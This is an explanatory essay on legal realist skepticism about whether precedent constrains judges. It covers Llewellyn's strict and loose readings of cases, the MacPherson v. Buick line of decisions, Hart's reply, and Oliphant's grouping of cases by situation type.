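# Legal Realist Skepticism About Whether Precedent Constrains Judges

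## What precedent is meant to do, and what the realists doubted

American legal realism was a loose movement of law professors and some judges in the 1920s and 1930s. The realists wanted to know how courts actually decide cases, and they doubted that published opinions give the true account. Much of their doubt concerned the practice of following precedent, which lawyers also call stare decisis. A precedent is a past decision that later courts ought to follow in similar cases.

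In countries whose law descends from England's, large parts of the law come from past judicial decisions rather than statutes. Without those decisions, as the British Supreme Court justice Lord Leggatt remarked in *Precedent in English Law* (2024), a judge would do whatever he or she thought right, with nothing to keep one judge's decisions in line with another's. The duty to follow precedent goes further than respect for experience. A person who comes to doubt her own past decision can reopen the question, but courts in these systems must as a rule follow a precedent even if they think it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes precedent as having practical authority, which means that it partly makes the law. A merely theoretical authority would give good reason to believe that the earlier court got the law right.

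### A bicycle and a coat

Suppose a customer leaves her bicycle at a repair shop. The owner forgets to lock the back door, a thief takes the bicycle overnight, and the customer sues. The owner points to a sign on his wall that reads "Goods left at customers' risk." The highest court of the state decides for the customer. The judges write that a business that takes charge of a customer's property must pay for it if it is lost through the business's carelessness, and that a sign on the wall makes no difference. They add that the owner would have won if the customer had signed a waiver.

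The judges needed the statement about carelessness and signs to reach their result, so it is the holding (ratio decidendi), the part of a decision that is said to bind later courts. Nobody had signed a waiver, so the remark about waivers is a dictum, a statement that was unnecessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. The distinction dates back to at least 1672, when an English chief justice, quoted by Leggatt, wrote that an opinion unnecessary to the judgment was "no judicial opinion". It is hard to apply in practice because judges rarely identify the holdings in their judgments, and even when a court does formulate one, later courts need not treat its exact words as binding.

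A year later, a diner hangs his coat in a restaurant's free cloakroom, the attendant wanders off, and somebody takes the coat. The bicycle holding, as worded, covers this loss. The trial judge may still distinguish the precedent, that is, decline to follow it because the new case differs in a way said to matter. She could rule that a business must pay for property it carelessly loses when it has charged for its service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on distinguishing: the new ruling must keep every condition of the old one, and it must still produce the old result. Adding the condition that the business charged a fee meets both limits, since the repair shop charged one.

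The trial judge cannot overrule the bicycle case because it comes from a court above hers. Lawyers call this vertical precedent. If the coat case reaches the highest court, the judges there face a decision of their own court, which is horizontal precedent, and most such courts may overrule themselves under certain conditions. But the House of Lords, then Britain's final court of appeal, confirmed in 1898 that its own past decisions bound it, and it kept to this rule until 1966 for fear that legal questions would otherwise never be settled. Under a rule that strict, judges are tempted to draw fine distinctions. In 1959 Lord Denning, faced with an earlier House of Lords decision he disliked about a paint shop, said it might be binding "if there is another such paint shop anywhere" but not in any other case.

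So the result depends on whether the fee matters, and the bicycle opinion does not mention fees. The maxim that courts should treat like cases alike does not help because, as Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, it is nearly a tautology until someone specifies what makes cases alike.

### The realists

The realists opposed a view of law that Etchemendy, in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (2021), sums up as "The law is out there, and we can find it". Behaviorism then dominated psychology, natural science was the model of real knowledge, and the realists borrowed vocabulary from both. Karl Llewellyn, an authority on sales law, taught students that a lawyer can read the same case strictly or loosely. Herman Oliphant wanted scholars to study what courts did on given facts more than the rules they announced. Max Radin thought that judges match each dispute to a situation type,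 a recurring pattern of facts such as the seller of a business promising not to compete. Underhill Moore tried to predict rulings against banks from how far a bank had strayed from normal banking practice. Joseph Hutcheson, a judge, wrote about the judicial hunch, and Jerome Frank looked for the sources of decisions in the judge's personality. The realists shared no common creed. Llewellyn and Frank counted twenty of them when Llewellyn surveyed the movement in 1931, but *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules* (2022) treats that list as contentious.

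### Two senses of constraint

"Constraint" has two easily confused meanings in this debate. A precedent exerts justificatory constraint when it rules out some outcomes as legally unjustifiable, and causal constraint when it changes what the judge decides. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter draws a related distinction in a footnote on judicial "fetters" in *Rethinking Legal Realism* (1997). He writes that all the realists thought that in at least many appeals legal reasons do not fetter the judge, but most thought that causes of some kind do, such as the judge's professional training.

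Either sort of constraint can occur without the other. Suppose a second repair shop loses a bicycle through an unlocked door, and the only outcome the precedent can justify is that the shop's owner pays. A trial judge who pities the owner can still find, against the evidence, that somebody locked the door. Barber (2023), in *Why Precedent Works*, lists this among the ways a judge can evade precedent. A judge can also deliberately misread the old case, recite its rule while covertly applying another, or ignore it, and the formal sanctions are few and hard to use. The precedent then constrains what she can justify but has no effect on what she does. The same is true of a judge whose decision agrees with the precedent but who would have made the owner pay without it.

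Suppose a judge could properly distinguish a precedent and would like to, but follows it because her colleagues would think poorly of the distinction. The precedent then changes an outcome that the law left open. Barber gives a reason to expect this: the legal rules of precedent are often too vague, and the penalties for breaking them too weak, to explain the force that lawyers and judges feel. He thinks the legal community's expectations account for the rest. If he is right, showing that the law leaves an appeal open does not establish that the judge was free in practice.

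### How much did the skeptics claim?

The weakest version of the skepticism, which can be called the indeterminacy claim, is that precedents fail to fix one justified answer in contested appeals. The claim concerns only justification, and it excludes easy cases, which people generally don't appeal. Llewellyn thought that in any case "doubtful enough to make litigation respectable", a judge has at least two authoritative premises available, and they contradict each other as applied to the dispute. He did not think all cases were like that. The judge Benjamin Cardozo had estimated in 1924 that legal rules settle nine cases in ten in advance, and by 1960, as *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules* records, Llewellyn accepted that a considerable percentage of American appeals were "foredoomed".

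Leiter defends a current form of the indeterminacy claim in *Realism about Precedent* (Leiter Reports, 2022). He worries that judges can often properly distinguish binding precedents that would block the result they want, though he does not accuse them of disregarding those precedents. They can do this because the law gives little guidance on which similarities are relevant. Judgments of relevance rest on half-formed and sometimes unconscious habits of classification, over which reasonable people differ. When the earlier court's reasons can permissibly be described in several ways, a duty to stay consistent with them rules out little.

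Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, identifies three sources of indeterminacy: the court may be free to overrule, the holding may be unclear, or the law may leave open whether to extend the case beyond its holding. On extension, he argues that a judge should pretend the holding is true and ask what else she would then believe. His example is a judge in 1971 who wonders whether the Fourth Amendment (on searches) and the Third (on quartering soldiers) give victims an implied right to sue. She assigns a probability of 0.10 to both doing so, 0.05 to the Fourth alone, 0.05 to the Third alone and 0.80 to neither. The Supreme Court then holds that the Fourth does. The two possibilities that conflict with the holding fall to zero, the other two keep their ratio of two to one, and her probability for the Third Amendment right rises from 0.15 to 0.67. She should therefore let a Third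 Amendment suit go ahead, although the holding does not mention that amendment.

This gives each judge an answer, but the answer depends on her starting beliefs, so it is little help to a litigant who wants to know what the court must do. A colleague who started with probabilities of 0.02 for both and 0.05 for the Fourth alone would end at about 0.29 and dismiss the suit. Capps accepts that judges with different starting beliefs can disagree in good faith, and he suspects that unclear holdings are a more serious problem for his side.

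The campaign-finance rulings he discusses seem to fit this pattern. In 2007 Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito distinguished a 2003 decision that had let stand a federal limit on corporate election advertising, while Justices Breyer and Ginsburg objected that the Court had in effect overruled it. The two pairs switched positions in 2012, when the precedent was *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision against limits on corporate political spending. Roberts and Alito saw no serious doubt that it governed a Montana law. Breyer and Ginsburg thought that Montana's court, which had upheld the law, might have been right even if *Citizens United* was correct. Three justices fit the pattern less well, because they did not treat every convenient distinction as available. In 2007 Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas wanted the same result as Roberts, but they rejected his distinction as unfaithful to the earlier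 case and called for overruling it openly.

Leiter uses the name "Core Claim" for a stronger, causal thesis that judges deciding cases respond primarily to the stimulus of the facts. The claim concerns facts that no legal rule makes relevant. Every judge responds to facts that a rule does make relevant, such as carelessness under a rule about careless loss, so that point is trivial. On this account, the judge in the coat case notices that the restaurant encouraged diners to use the cloakroom, thinks it unfair to send this diner away with nothing, and then writes an opinion around the bicycle case. Leiter finds some version of the Core Claim in all the major realists, but he insists on the word "primarily" because none of them, except perhaps Moore, held that rules never matter.

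The remaining claim is the no-constraint claim, that precedent never constrains judges at all. Hardly anyone held it as a claim about what causes judges' decisions. Llewellyn complained in 1931 that Moore (chiefly in conversation), Oliphant and Wesley Sturges seemed at times to verge on the view that orthodox rules have only a negligible influence on judges, a position he said he could not understand. As a claim about what justifies decisions, it has come up mainly as an objection. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a later court may add conditions to a holding so long as the old result still follows. Capps reports Larry Alexander's reply that a lawyer can always find some difference between two cases, so the constraint in Raz's theory looks "illusory". Alexander himself defends the binding force of holdings, and his argument counts against Raz's theory but does not show that courts actually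 treat precedent this way.

Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others. A judge might follow the nearest precedent out of habit even when the law does not determine the outcome of an appeal. Or the law might determine the outcome, but the judge might still decide the case on grounds of fairness.

### Leiter's case against the popular picture

Many accounts of realism describe a different view, which Leiter calls the Received View. It holds that judges exercise unfettered discretion to reach results that suit their personal tastes and values, then rationalize those results with legal rules. Leiter quotes versions of it from Ronald Dworkin, Frederick Schauer and working judges. He keeps the part about rationalization but rejects the claims about unfettered discretion and personal taste.

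Leiter's argument starts from the fact that most realists wanted to help lawyers forecast what courts will do. Nobody can forecast a choice that has no causes, and a choice caused by a judge's private quirks is hardly easier to forecast, because no lawyer could collect the necessary facts about the judge's life. Frank accepted this and concluded that decisions are unpredictable. Llewellyn, Oliphant, Radin, Moore and Felix Cohen looked for patterns, so they must have supposed that decisions have causes that many judges share, such as professional training or familiarity with the customs of a trade. Leiter calls them the Sociological Wing of the movement and puts Frank and Hutcheson in an Idiosyncrasy Wing. He calls attributing Frank's view to all the realists "Frankification." Even Frank fits the popular picture badly, since he thought that decisions have hidden psychological causes, which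 leaves little room for free choice.

The negative half of this seems right, since people who spent years trying to predict decisions cannot have thought them a matter of whim. The positive half owes more to Leiter, who calls his article a philosophical reconstruction and concedes that the realists were clearer about the patterns than about what produced them. *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules* also finds a tension between two of their explanations, one from factors outside the law and the other from "working" rules that differ from the rules on the books. Still, the correction matters for precedent. A past case can hardly have a regular effect on later ones if decisions depend on each judge's idiosyncrasies, but if judges respond alike to types of situation, precedents framed at that level of detail could guide them quite well. Oliphant did call his 1928 article "A Return to Stare Decisis".

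### What each kind of evidence can test

The realists tested little of this. According to Leiter Reports (2012), American realists almost entirely avoided social-scientific methods when defending their skepticism that legal doctrine causally influences decisions. The evidence has to come from several kinds of sources, and no single kind covers all three claims.

Legal technique, meaning the moves that lawyers accept as proper, bears on the indeterminacy claim. A catalog of accepted ways to narrow or widen a case shows that judges have room to choose, though not how often they use it. Formal models treat the same question more exactly by representing each case as a set of factors, which are features that favor one side or the other, and working out which outcomes remain open. If a model rules out even one outcome, it refutes the claim that precedent places no limit on what a judge can justify,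 at least for a reader who accepts the model's rules for distinguishing cases. Neither the study of technique nor formal models can show what causes a judge to decide a case one way or the other.

Readings of decided cases can support the Core Claim if they show that outcomes line up with facts the opinions don't discuss. But the same pattern would appear if judges were following a narrower rule that they never wrote down. Judges' testimony is also evidence about what causes their decisions. Judges are best placed to observe those causes, but they may not know what moved them or may prefer not to admit it.

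Researchers can use court statistics to test the Core Claim and the causal version of the no-constraint claim across many decisions, for instance by checking whether judges vote differently once a precedent exists. But the disputes that reach court are not a representative sample. Radin observed in 1942 that courts are mostly asked about marginal cases, which makes the law look less stable than it is, and a sample of appeals omits every dispute that a clear precedent settled before anyone sued. Experiments avoid this problem because a researcher can give the same facts to two groups of judges, or to a language model twice, and change only the precedent. A reliable difference in outcomes would be causal constraint, and would refute the claim that precedent never has a causal effect on outcomes. To find out whether facts weigh more than rules, the researcher has to vary both, and the result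 then holds for the kind of case tested.

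## How one case can be read strictly or loosely

### Llewellyn's argument

The best-known argument for the indeterminacy claim is in Llewellyn's *The Bramble Bush* (1930), a book of advice for law students. Llewellyn proposed to work from what judges had done about precedent rather than what they had said about it, but his account begins sympathetically. He described precedent, in its broadest sense, as an official doing again, in similar circumstances, roughly what he or his predecessor did before. Like habit, it arises because solving a problem takes effort and people dislike reopening one they have solved. In time the repeated practice also comes to seem right, and people resent departures from it. Llewellyn saw practical merits too. An inexperienced judge can learn from predecessors, the record of past practice exposes a biased judge, and even a foolish practice lets people plan if they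 know the courts will continue it.

It is hard to say what a past case decided. Under the doctrine Llewellyn calls orthodox, every case lays down a rule, which is presumptively the ground the court gave for its decision. But a judge has no power to decide what is not before him. A later court may therefore read the case strictly by going back to the facts and the procedural issue, finding that the dispute was narrower than the language of the opinion, and limiting the ruling to that dispute. Llewellyn jokes about a rule narrowed until it covers only "redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars", and he thinks that a court which confines a case to its particular facts has in effect overruled it.

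The same courts also use a loose reading, which treats a court as having decided every point on which it chose to rest its decision, however broadly it stated the point and however little the facts called for it. Lawyers often treat dicta the same way, and at the extreme they argue from sentences in old opinions without looking at the disputes that produced them. The bicycle case, read strictly, concerns a paying customer and an unlocked door, but a loose reading extends it to any business that takes charge of anybody's property and treats the remark about waivers as good law too.

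Judges use the strict reading to get rid of precedents they find troublesome and the loose reading to build on helpful ones, sometimes in a single opinion. Llewellyn insists that both readings are "recognized, legitimate, honorable", judged by the practice of the most respected courts. If one were a trick, a judge who used it would be breaking the rules of precedent, and those rules might still settle the dispute. Since both are proper, a judge who applies accepted methods honestly can get two different rules from one case. Llewellyn therefore infers that in most doubtful cases the precedents stay ambiguous until the court has decided whether it welcomes each one.

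Llewellyn therefore told students to read every case twice, asking first how much a later court that welcomed it could fairly make it stand for, and then how much even a hostile court could not avoid. An advocate has to offer the judge a respectable route through the precedents, which Llewellyn calls a technical ladder, and persuade the judge on the facts that the client ought to win. To predict which reading a court will choose, a lawyer needs to know about the judges, the line of business and the times.

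Llewellyn adds that the strict reading is harder. Anyone can find a sentence in an old opinion and apply it, but showing that the sentence was beside the point takes close analysis. So precedent binds an unskillful judge, while a skillful one "has the knife in hand" and can free himself. Llewellyn rather liked this arrangement, because it gives weak judges the benefit of strong predecessors and lets strong judges escape the errors of weak ones. The two senses of constraint therefore separate in the weak judge's case, since he is causally constrained by a precedent that he could justifiably have distinguished. How often this happens presumably also depends on the lawyers, since a good advocate can supply the distinction to a mediocre judge.

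### From *Thomas v. Winchester* to *MacPherson v. Buick*

In a line of New York decisions about defective products, judges read the same cases both strictly and loosely. The line starts from an English case of 1842, *Winterbottom v. Wright*, in which a mail coach broke down and crippled its driver. He sued the contractor who had supplied the coach and lost, because the contractor had made his promise to the Postmaster General, not to him. Lawyers call this the rule of privity of contract, and American courts soon adopted it.

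The exception came in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), which *Reason and Precedent in the Law* recounts. Mary Ann Thomas nearly died after taking belladonna, a poison, from a jar labeled as extract of dandelion. Winchester's firm had mislabeled the jar and sold it to a druggist, who sold it to a second druggist, who sold it to her husband. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held Winchester liable although he had no contract with her. Chief Justice Ruggles wrote that Winchester's duty arose from the danger to human life. He compared the mislabeled jar to a loaded gun in the hands of a child and contrasted it with a carriage, which he did not consider imminently dangerous.

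For two decades the court kept the exception small. In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), a cracked flywheel on a circular saw flew apart after five years of use and killed someone. The maker won because the judges thought such an injury was not the natural or expected result of making a flawed wheel. In *Losee v. Clute* (1873), a steam boiler exploded in a village. Lott noted testimony that the makers had built it badly out of poor iron and knew it would stand next to houses and stores, where an explosion was likely to kill. The makers still won, because the court held that they owed the injured neighbor no duty and answered only to the company that had bought the boiler.

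*Devlin v. Smith* (1882) went the other way. A builder put up a ninety-foot scaffold for a painting contractor and nailed a joint that builders customarily lashed with rope. It gave way, and one of the contractor's painters fell to his death. The painter had no contract with the builder, but Judge Rapallo wrote that the facts came "fairly within the principle of *Thomas v. Winchester*". About twenty-five years later the court let a servant recover for the eye she lost when a bottle of carbonated water exploded. A physicist had tested seventy-five of the bottler's bottles and five had burst, so the injury was far from inevitable. A case about an exploding coffee urn soon had the same result.

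In 1916 the court had to decide whether a car was more like the poison or the flywheel in the earlier cases. The wooden spokes of a wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick had crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and sold the car to a dealer, who resold it to MacPherson. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) held for the majority that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care.

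Cardozo read *Thomas* both loosely and strictly within a paragraph. He took its principle broadly, as a duty to avoid injury wherever the danger is foreseeable. But he set aside its examples of harmless products, including the awkward one of the carriage, commenting that some of them "might be rejected to-day". The 1852 case did not involve a carriage, so he was entitled to treat that example as a dictum.

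Cardozo read the two unwelcome cases strictly. In *Loop*, he noted, the maker had shown the flaw to the buyer, who wanted a cheap wheel, and the danger could hardly have been imminent, since the wheel lasted five years. *Losee*, he wrote, "must be confined to its special facts". The buyer had tested the boiler himself, and the makers knew that their own test was not the final one. Cardozo said the decision rested on the remoteness of the risk, although the court had also denied that the makers owed the neighbor any duty. By Llewellyn's account of what confining a case to its facts means, Cardozo had overruled *Losee* without saying so.

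Cardozo drew the new rule from the welcome cases. If the scaffold and coffee-urn decisions had extended *Thomas*, he reasoned, the court was committed to the extension. Scaffolds and urns are not meant to destroy anything and are dangerous only when badly made. The exception therefore had to extend beyond poisons, explosives and weapons to anything "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made", if the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. He left open whether the makers of component parts owed the same duty.

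Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented alone. He had written the opinion in the carbonated-water case and objected in part to his colleagues' use of it. He read the court's precedents as making exceptions only for articles whose ordinary use endangers life. He conceded that Cardozo's view of *Devlin* might have some "logical force", but argued that Rapallo would hardly have placed the scaffold within the principle of *Thomas* unless he thought scaffolds inherently dangerous. The two judges also emphasized different facts. Cardozo stressed that Buick had designed the car to go fifty miles an hour, while Bartlett stressed that MacPherson was driving at eight when the wheel broke. Courts elsewhere had also split. A federal court had held that cars fell outside the *Thomas* rule, over what Cardozo called a vigorous dissent, while Kentucky's highest court had taken the opposite view.

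All this supports Llewellyn, but it doesn't fit his scheme neatly. He describes a strict reader who draws a narrow rule from the facts and a loose reader who draws a broad one from the court's words. Cardozo, however, drew a broad rule from *Devlin* by looking past Rapallo's words to the scaffold itself, and Bartlett drew a narrow one by keeping to the words. A later judge chooses both what to look at and how far to generalize from it, and these choices combine in more than two ways. Julius Stone's later count of the rules that one case could support suggests that, if anything, Llewellyn understated how much freedom judges have.

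### Does it follow that any result will do?

A precedent can have two acceptable readings and still rule out some outcomes. Llewellyn's own advice implies this, since he tells students to look for the part of a case that even a hostile court cannot get around, which assumes there is one. A precedent leaves a dispute open only when its widest fair reading covers the dispute and its narrowest does not.

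The table compares the rules that Cardozo and Bartlett drew from the New York cases. Its last row describes an invented case.

| Defective article | Is the maker liable to a stranger under Cardozo's rule? | Under Bartlett's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled poison (*Thomas*) | Yes | Yes |
| Saw wheel with a flaw the buyer knew about (*Loop*) | No | No |
| Boiler that the buyer tested (*Losee*) | No | No |
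| Scaffold (*Devlin*) | Yes | Yes |
| Car with a rotten wheel (*MacPherson*) | Yes | No |
| Footstool that could hurt someone only by a freak accident | No | No |

The rules agree on every decided case, as they had to for both judges to claim the court's precedents as support. They also agree about the footstool, because Cardozo required a probable danger, not just a possible one. A druggist who mislabeled another jar of belladonna in 1916 would have lost under either rule. Even *Losee* influenced the rule that displaced it, since Cardozo required that people will use the thing "without new tests" and distinguished the boiler on that point.

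So the precedents did not dictate the result in *MacPherson*, but they did limit the rules that either judge could offer. Precedent restricted later courts more, because once the majority had ruled, a New York trial judge could no longer adopt Bartlett's reading in a similar case, whatever its merits before the ruling.

A skeptic can answer that courts observe this restriction only out of courtesy, since a court could limit any unwelcome precedent to facts as particular as Llewellyn's redheaded Walpoles and then avoid it in every later case. But if confining a case to its facts amounts to overruling it, as Llewellyn says, then Cardozo's court could do so because it was dealing with its own past decisions, while a trial judge faced with *MacPherson* could not.

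Leiter Reports (2024) explains that the realist argument uses "legitimate" in a sociological sense, to mean whatever lawyers and judges actually accept. Lawyers accept distinguishing as a technique but still reject particular distinctions, as three justices rejected Chief Justice Roberts's in the 2007 campaign-finance case. The sociological test therefore rules out some readings that a clever judge could write. It helps less when the profession is split, because nobody has said how many lawyers must accept a reading to make it legitimate.

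### Hart's reply

The most influential criticism of the realists came from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (Hart 1961), starts with two fathers who want their sons to take off their hats in church. One father states the rule, and the other takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The second boy has to work out which details matter, such as whether he must use the same hand, do it slowly, or put the hat under the seat. Precedent teaches by example, as the second father does, and legislation teaches by stating rules.

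Hart then argues that the contrast is smaller than it looks, because stated rules also leave some cases unsettled. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until a case arises they have not settled how much quiet they would give up for children's play. Hart calls this "open texture", meaning that every rule has a core of plain cases and a margin where somebody has to choose.

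Hart's account of precedent concedes a good deal to Llewellyn. There is no single method for finding the rule of a case and no uniquely correct way of wording it. Courts bound by a precedent may narrow its rule by distinguishing the case, or widen it by dropping a restriction that no statute or earlier precedent requires, and Cardozo did both. But Hart also holds that there is very little doubt about the rule in the vast majority of decided cases, that lawyers often agree that a given wording is adequate, and that the English system has produced a great many rules as determinate as any statute.

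Hart argues that a rule can bind without settling every case in advance: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." For example, a person who promises to visit a friend may properly stay with someone who has fallen dangerously ill, and nobody infers from this that promises never bind. According to Hart, the skeptic is sometimes a "disappointed absolutist", who expected rules to settle everything in advance and concludes that there are none because they don't.

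Hart also answers the argument from hunches. An experienced chess player moves a bishop without thinking about the rule for bishops, but she is still following it, as she would show by citing it if challenged. Similarly, judges who reach conclusions before they search for authorities may still be following rules, which weakens one argument for the Core Claim. But a judge who picked a rule afterwards as a pretext would also cite it if challenged. Hart admits that this happens but thinks it evident that most decisions are not like that. He cites no study of judges to support this view.

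The chapter also discusses the slogan that the law is whatever the courts say it is. An official scorer's rulings are final, but a scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has still made a mistake. If scorers could award runs as they pleased, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Michael Green, in *The Real Legal Realism* (2013), a review for Jotwell, argues that the comparison is weaker than it appears, because a judge's interpretation often binds other officials in later cases and an umpire's does not. Hart had noted this difference himself and granted that courts have a much wider power to make law. The comparison still establishes the only point he needed, that a final decision can be wrong.

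Leiter objects that Hart answered an argument the realists did not rely on. Hart finds indeterminacy in the open texture of language, whereas the realists found it in conflicting but equally legitimate methods of reading a statute or a case, so that a judge can face two rules whose words are both clear. The New York cases support Leiter. "Imminently dangerous" is a vague phrase, and part of the dispute over cars was about its borderline. But even if the court in *Thomas* had written a precise list of poisons, explosives and firearms, the scaffold decision would still have raised the question that divided Cardozo from Bartlett, whether to follow what the court had written or what it had done.

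But Leiter goes too far when he adds that Hart never engages the realists' main arguments. Hart's passage on narrowing and widening describes two of the methods Llewellyn had in mind. Hart does not explain, however, why such freedom should leave most rules determinate. He reports that it has done so in England, but that is a claim about how many disputes are doubtful, and Llewellyn never held that most of them are. Llewellyn began a book on the subject in 1938, partly to correct misreadings of his views, and abandoned it after two years. It appeared only in 2011, as *The Theory of Rules*. Green notes in a review that Llewellyn repeatedly says there that rules can and frequently do guide judges in deciding cases.

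### Why appeals are a misleading sample

In the same manuscript Llewellyn explained where the exaggerated picture comes from: legal scholars study appeals, where easy cases are scarce.

A dispute is harder to settle when the precedent can be read two ways. Suppose a customer claims $10,000 from a business, and a lawsuit would cost each side $2,000. If a clear precedent leads both to put the customer's chances at 90 percent, she expects to come away from court with $7,000, and the business expects to lose $11,000. Any settlement between those sums suits them both. Now suppose the precedent has two respectable readings, and each side believes the reading that favors it. The customer puts her chances at 80 percent and will take no less than $6,000. The business puts them at 30 percent and will pay no more than $5,000, so they go to court.

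Even modest selection of this kind can make precedent seem to settle far fewer disputes than it does. Imagine a thousand disputes, of which precedent clearly settles nine hundred, in line with Cardozo's estimate of nine in ten. If one in fifty of the clear disputes and half of the doubtful ones reach an appellate court, the judges hear eighteen clear appeals and fifty doubtful ones. Someone who read only the published opinions would conclude that precedent fails to settle nearly three quarters of disputes, though the true figure is a tenth. The line from *Thomas* to *MacPherson* is even more selective. It consists of a few appeals over sixty-four years, which teachers retell because the judges disagreed. The reports leave out the druggists who paid after 1852 on their lawyers' advice.

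For this reason, examples of appeals in which judges could read the precedents either way, however many there are, can't refute the view that precedent usually determines the outcome of disputes. Settlements don't prove that view either. Parties settle when they expect the same outcome, and they may expect it because they know the local judges' sympathies. If a county's judges always found some way to compensate injured children, a manufacturer would pay an injured child's family even if the precedents favored the manufacturer.

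Frederick Schauer makes a related complaint in *Legal Realism Untamed* (2013). He argues that confining realism to hard appeals tames it, because the realists also doubted that the rules in the books explain decisions where those rules look clear. Llewellyn's terminology fits this broader version. Green reports, from Schauer's introduction to *The Theory of Rules*, that Llewellyn counted as a rule of law whatever regularly determines official decisions, even if it fails the official tests of validity. The books might then state a clear rule about the county's injured children that does not match what its judges do. This is a claim about what causes decisions, and Leiter Reports treats even the more modest claim, that indeterminacy shows up mostly on appeal, as empirical. It credits the realists with extensive evidence from many areas of law.

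### Llewellyn's later view

Thirty years after *The Bramble Bush*, Llewellyn published *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), a study of how appellate courts decide cases. In it he expanded the two readings into a list of sixty-four techniques for following, narrowing, avoiding or expanding a precedent. He nonetheless argued that appellate decisions are largely predictable, and he wrote the book partly to reassure lawyers who had lost confidence in the appellate courts.

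Llewellyn could hold both views because a judge's choice of technique can be predictable even when the law permits several. He named fourteen "steadying factors" that make the choice easier to predict without removing any of the permitted techniques. Appellate judges share a legal training and a body of doctrine. They work from a fixed trial record, on issues that counsel have already narrowed. They decide as a group and must publish reasons. Together, these conditions make it likely that different judges will choose the same technique.

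Llewellyn also relied on "situation sense", his term for a judge's grasp of the type of situation behind a dispute and of what would be a sensible rule for it. *MacPherson* was one of his examples. In Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law*, the legal scholar Strauss recalls Llewellyn's remark that the decision was unfair to Buick on its own facts. The supplier's paint had hidden the bad wood in the wheel, and MacPherson had hauled heavy stones in the car for a year, though Cardozo cited evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect. Llewellyn still thought the decision perfect for the situation, an economy in which factories sold mass-produced goods to strangers through dealers. This refines the advice in *The Bramble Bush* to win the judge over on the facts. The facts that count most are the ones a case shares with others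 of its type, so a lawyer who knows the type can forecast the result even when the precedents allow two different ones.

The evidence for this predictability is weaker than the evidence for the catalog. Llewellyn worked mainly from published opinions, which can show which techniques judges used but not whether a lawyer could have predicted the result. A reader who already knows that MacPherson won will easily conclude that the situation required it. Bartlett had sat on the same court for years, with much the same training and the same record, and he did not sense that the situation required that result.

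Leiter argues instead that the later Llewellyn made situation sense cryptic by turning it into a special faculty for detecting "immanent laws" in the facts. He prefers Radin's earlier and plainer version, in which a judge recognizes a standard transaction because he met it in practice or in ordinary life and absorbed the local idea of fair dealing along with it. A researcher could test Radin's version by checking whether judges who once practiced in a trade decide its disputes alike, but it is hard to see how anyone could test Llewellyn's later version.

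## Proposals to read cases for their facts and outcomes

### Oliphant and the promise not to compete

Two years before *The Bramble Bush*, Oliphant had suggested that lawyers would find more order in the cases if they paid less attention to the opinions. In "A Return to Stare Decisis", published in the *American Bar Association Journal* in 1928, he argued that courts respond much more to the facts in front of them than to the "over-general and outworn abstractions in opinions and treatises", a phrase Leiter quotes. He proposed setting the stated doctrine aside, noting what had happened and who won, and grouping the decisions by situation type.

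Oliphant's example was the promise not to compete. Suppose a baker sells her shop and promises the buyer that she won't open another in the same town for five years. Her assistant had made the same promise to her when she hired him. Courts had enforced some of these promises and not others, so the decisions seemed to conflict to anyone looking for a single rule. The conflict disappeared when Oliphant sorted the decisions by who had made the promise. The courts had enforced every promise made by someone selling a business and none made by an employee.

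Oliphant thought that both groups of decisions made sense. Leiter Reports' *The So-Called “New Legal Realism Project”* explains that nobody would buy a business if the seller could open up again, so enforcing the seller's promise not to compete was good economics. But the informal norms of working life at the time disfavored such promises by employees. Oliphant remarked that the judges' opinions did not mention these norms.

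He wanted to repair precedent. The doctrine he objected to was too general to match what courts did, so a judge who claimed to follow it was not really following anything. A rule that courts enforce the seller's promise but not the employee's is narrow enough to describe the decisions, so a trial judge could follow it and a lawyer could use it to advise a client.

Other realists organized whole fields this way. Leon Green arranged his 1931 casebook on torts, the law of civil wrongs such as careless injury, by kinds of event. It had chapters on surgical operations, the keeping of animals, and traffic and transportation, where other casebooks had chapters on negligence and strict liability. When the realists could not write a separate rule for each situation, they favored a general standard that directs judges to the norms of the trade. Llewellyn's sales article for the Uniform Commercial Code,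 a model statute for the American states, requires merchants to observe "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in the trade". Leiter points out that a judge who follows this provision does what the realists believed judges did anyway.

### How good was the evidence?

Lawyers had already noticed the difference between sellers and employees. In *Statement By Taft J Of Permissible Restraints*, a section of his treatise on contracts, Samuel Williston quotes a list of promises that courts generally upheld, which William Howard Taft compiled as a federal appeals judge. Taft sorted the promises by transaction and put the seller of a business first. In 1916, according to another section, *Promises Ancillary To Contracts Of Employment*, the House of Lords held that a seller's promise and an employee's promise should be treated differently. By the time Oliphant wrote, an English trial judge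 could therefore have made the same distinction as Oliphant just by following a stated rule.

This weakens the example as evidence for the Core Claim, which concerns facts that no legal rule makes relevant. How much depends on which decisions Oliphant had in mind. He attributed the employee decisions to "guild regulations", which Leiter takes to mean the rules of labor unions, but the phrase fits the craft guilds of earlier centuries at least as well. If the decisions were that old, the Lords may have done what Oliphant was asking courts to do, by putting into words a pattern that earlier judges had followed without stating it.

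Sellers and employees also differ in several ways at once. The seller has received a price for the promise and usually bargains with the buyer on fairly equal terms, while the employee may have had no choice and may lose his livelihood. The pattern suggests that judges care about one or more of these differences, but it does not show which. The answer matters for a manager who sells his shares in the company on the day he leaves it, because he is both a seller and an employee.

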